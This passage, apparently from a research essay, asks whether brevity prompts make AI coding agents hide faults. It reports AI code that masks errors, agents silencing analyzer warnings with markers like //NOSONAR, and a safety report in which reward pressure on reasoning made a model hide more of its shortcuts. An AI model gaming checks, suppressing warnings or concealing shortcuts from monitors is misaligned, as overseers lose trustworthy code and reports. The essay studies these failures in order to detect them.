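Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, describes a function that logs an error when it fails to save data but still returns the status "ok". Parris built a scanner with 15 checks for this and related ways of hiding failure, and ran it on 955 files attributed to AI and 955 written by people. The AI files averaged 0.435 serious findings per file, compared with 0.242 for the human files. Some of these findings may not be faults, since a programmer can have a good reason to let a program continue after an error.

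Parris suspects that training is responsible, because people who rate a model's code notice a crash and penalize it but may not notice a wrong result from a program that keeps running. This is plausible, but comparing finished files can't test it.

LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports that the toolmakers GitClear and GitKraken analyzed 623 million code changes and found 47% more "error masking" in 2026 than in their base year. They measured error masking by the density of blocks that catch errors, operators that skip missing values, and placeholder functions that suppress signs of unexpected input. GitClear's chief executive, Bill Harding, says that AI writes code that never raises an error instead of working out which inputs the code might receive.

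The measure doesn't distinguish useful error handlers from harmful ones. AI-assisted changes made up only about a quarter of the total, and the published figures don't link the increase to any kind of prompt.

Asking for less code might reduce error masking. Catching an error usually takes extra lines, so an agent that leaves them out produces a shorter program that fails visibly. But an agent could also save lines by shortening the error handling it keeps. In work by Chen, Bian and colleagues, a model asked to "optimize performance" replaced specific error handling with an empty block that discarded the error information. No study seems to have measured which happens more often when a prompt asks for brevity.

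### Faults outside the analyzer's rules

Chen, Bian and colleagues also tested whether an analyzer, Semgrep, could prevent this kind of damage. GPT-5-Nano revised 24 small programs for ten rounds under each of four kinds of request. In one condition, Semgrep inspected every revision, and the system rejected any with a new vulnerability. Claude Opus 4.5 then reviewed the first and last versions for security problems, including lost protections that Semgrep might have missed.

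| Safeguard | Less secure according to Semgrep | Less secure according to the AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Semgrep | 0% | 20.8% |
| Tests | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Semgrep and tests | 0% | 12.5% |
| Full system with a list of protected guards | 0% | 2.1% |

Kadam's review cites the rise in hidden damage with Semgrep alone. The researchers suggest this happened because the model treated a clean scan as proof of safety and attempted bigger changes. Their figures don't support this explanation, since the model added and deleted about 71,300 lines with the gate and 72,000 without it.

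The increase may be due to chance. The percentages correspond to 12 and 20 of 96 revision sequences, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 12% of the time, even if the sequences were independent. Adding tests to the gate also brought the rate back down to 12.5%. A safer conclusion is that the gate eliminated the damage Semgrep could detect and had no measurable effect on the rest.

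The full system worked much better. It identifies guards by name, such as function names that begin with "validate", or by their position between a user's input and a sensitive operation, and rejects revisions that remove them. But it completed only 77% of the requested changes, so some of its advantage may come from making fewer changes that could do harm.

An agent can also suppress an analyzer's warnings without changing how the program works. In Java, the comment `//NOSONAR` turns off all SonarQube warnings for that line. A different marker can turn off a rule for a whole class, including code added later. *CodeCureAgent* (2025), a system that repairs code in response to warnings, uses these markers for warnings it classifies as false alarms. That use is legitimate, but a wrong classification would hide a real fault. Splitting a large function can similarly improve a complexity score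 without changing how the program works.

An agent can hide a fault from an analyzer without intending to deceive anyone. If it is told to reduce the number of warnings, suppressing one may be the shortest way to do so. AI judges also scored the analyzer feedback loop lower than best-of-n, which is a milder sign that fewer warnings don't always mean better code.

### Reports that leave out what nobody tested

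Suppose an agent writes the three-line quantity function, tries it with "3" and with blank text, and reports "All tests pass." The report is true, but a reader may assume the agent also tried a negative number. A longer report could have listed the inputs the agent tried.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a real system for running AI agents, in which an automated audit was supposed to confirm that certain rules always held. The audit's summary counted only the checks that failed, so checks that crashed were left out, and the audit printed "all invariants hold". In a later case, 67 checks ran empty code for months and passed every time. The problem surfaced only when someone deliberately broke a rule to test a new check and the check still passed.

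Faulty code caused both of these omissions, not a request for brevity. But models told to keep prose answers short are sometimes more likely to leave a false premise uncorrected. This suggests that a word limit could also make an agent leave out problems when it reports on its work. Nobody seems to have tested whether agents with a word limit mention failed or skipped tests less often.

Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) gives a related result from a small training run, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The model's written reasoning affected its reward, so admitting to a shortcut could count against it. Words associated with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of the shortcuts themselves increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

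If these measures cover the same shortcuts, the number that the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the reward didn't depend on the reasoning, the rate at which the model mentioned shortcuts stayed about the same, which makes it more likely that the pressure on its reasoning caused the change.

Training that discourages a model from mentioning a problem can therefore reduce the mentions without reducing the problem. Asking for a short report in a prompt may not have the same effect.

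### Does shorter code expose faults?

People who favor brevity can reply that long code hides faults too. The two useless checks in the 12-line quantity function make it look careful, and a reviewer might not notice if the third were missing. The missing limit is easier to notice in the three-line version because there is so little other code to read.

Shukla and colleagues' results give some support to this reply. Programs that became more complex tended to have more vulnerabilities, with a correlation of 0.64. The relationship remained after they controlled for the kind of request, the number of rounds and features of the original program. But complex code might contain more faults without making each one harder to find.

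*Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) cites earlier studies in which human reviewers were more effective on smaller changes. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) found that reviewers paid less attention as pull requests grew, and that files shown later in a review had more undetected bugs. However, it did not find that small pull requests were inherently safer. One possible reason is that a very small change may not give reviewers enough context.

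These studies compare different changes, and a smaller change usually does less, so they don't show what happens when the same change is written in fewer lines. A direct test would put the same faults into a long and a short version of one program and count how many reviewers found each fault. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) used a similar method, with three deliberate faults in a change of about 100 lines, but it studied splitting a change into parts instead of shortening it.

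Making code easier to read helps only if someone reads it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that other agents were the only recorded reviewers for 57.6% of the reviewed pull requests from agents. Humans alone reviewed 8.1%, and both took part in the rest. Some people may have read the code without commenting. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, students who accepted the agent's edits automatically tended to understand their programs less well.

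AI reviewers may not catch these defects. When Parris had a language model look for hidden failures, it reported about one for every 44 that the scanner flagged. Many of the scanner's reports may have been false alarms, but a difference that large suggests the model also missed real problems.

### How to tell a repair from concealment

A useful check compares code written with and without the brevity instruction, using the same model and tasks:

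1. **Run hidden tests.** An agent's own tests are a poor substitute. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, trained a model to write better tests for its bug fixes. Even so, the share of accepted fixes that were correct rose only from 26.8% to 41.7%, in a set that included many wrong fixes.
2. **Try hostile inputs.** For the quantity function, these include 0, −5, 1.5, blank text and a billion. Give every version the same inputs, including the original.
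3. **Count all the defects.** Issue density alone can mislead.
4. **Use a measure that the prompt didn't name.** If the prompt asks for fewer lines or warnings, count missing guards or have a programmer review the code without knowing which prompt produced it.
5. **Give the ordinary prompt an equal budget.** It should get as many attempts as the brevity prompt, and the same rule for choosing the best one.

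The three-line quantity function fails this check at the second step because it accepts 0 and −5, which the original rejects. All three versions accept an order for a billion items. That may well be a defect, but shortening the code neither caused nor fixed it.

The tests also need checking, which can be done by deliberately deleting a necessary guard and running them again. If the tests still pass, they can't be used to tell whether the agent removed that guard. Mohsin and colleagues apply the same idea when they search for fixes, and give no credit to a test that passes on both the original and the repaired code.

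A few clean results aren't enough to call an instruction safe. If $M$ independent runs all keep their guards, the true rate $p$ at which the agent drops one could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/M}$$

This gives the 14% limit for the 20 or so checks in Ponytail's safety test. The limit falls below 5% after 59 clean runs and below 1% after 299.
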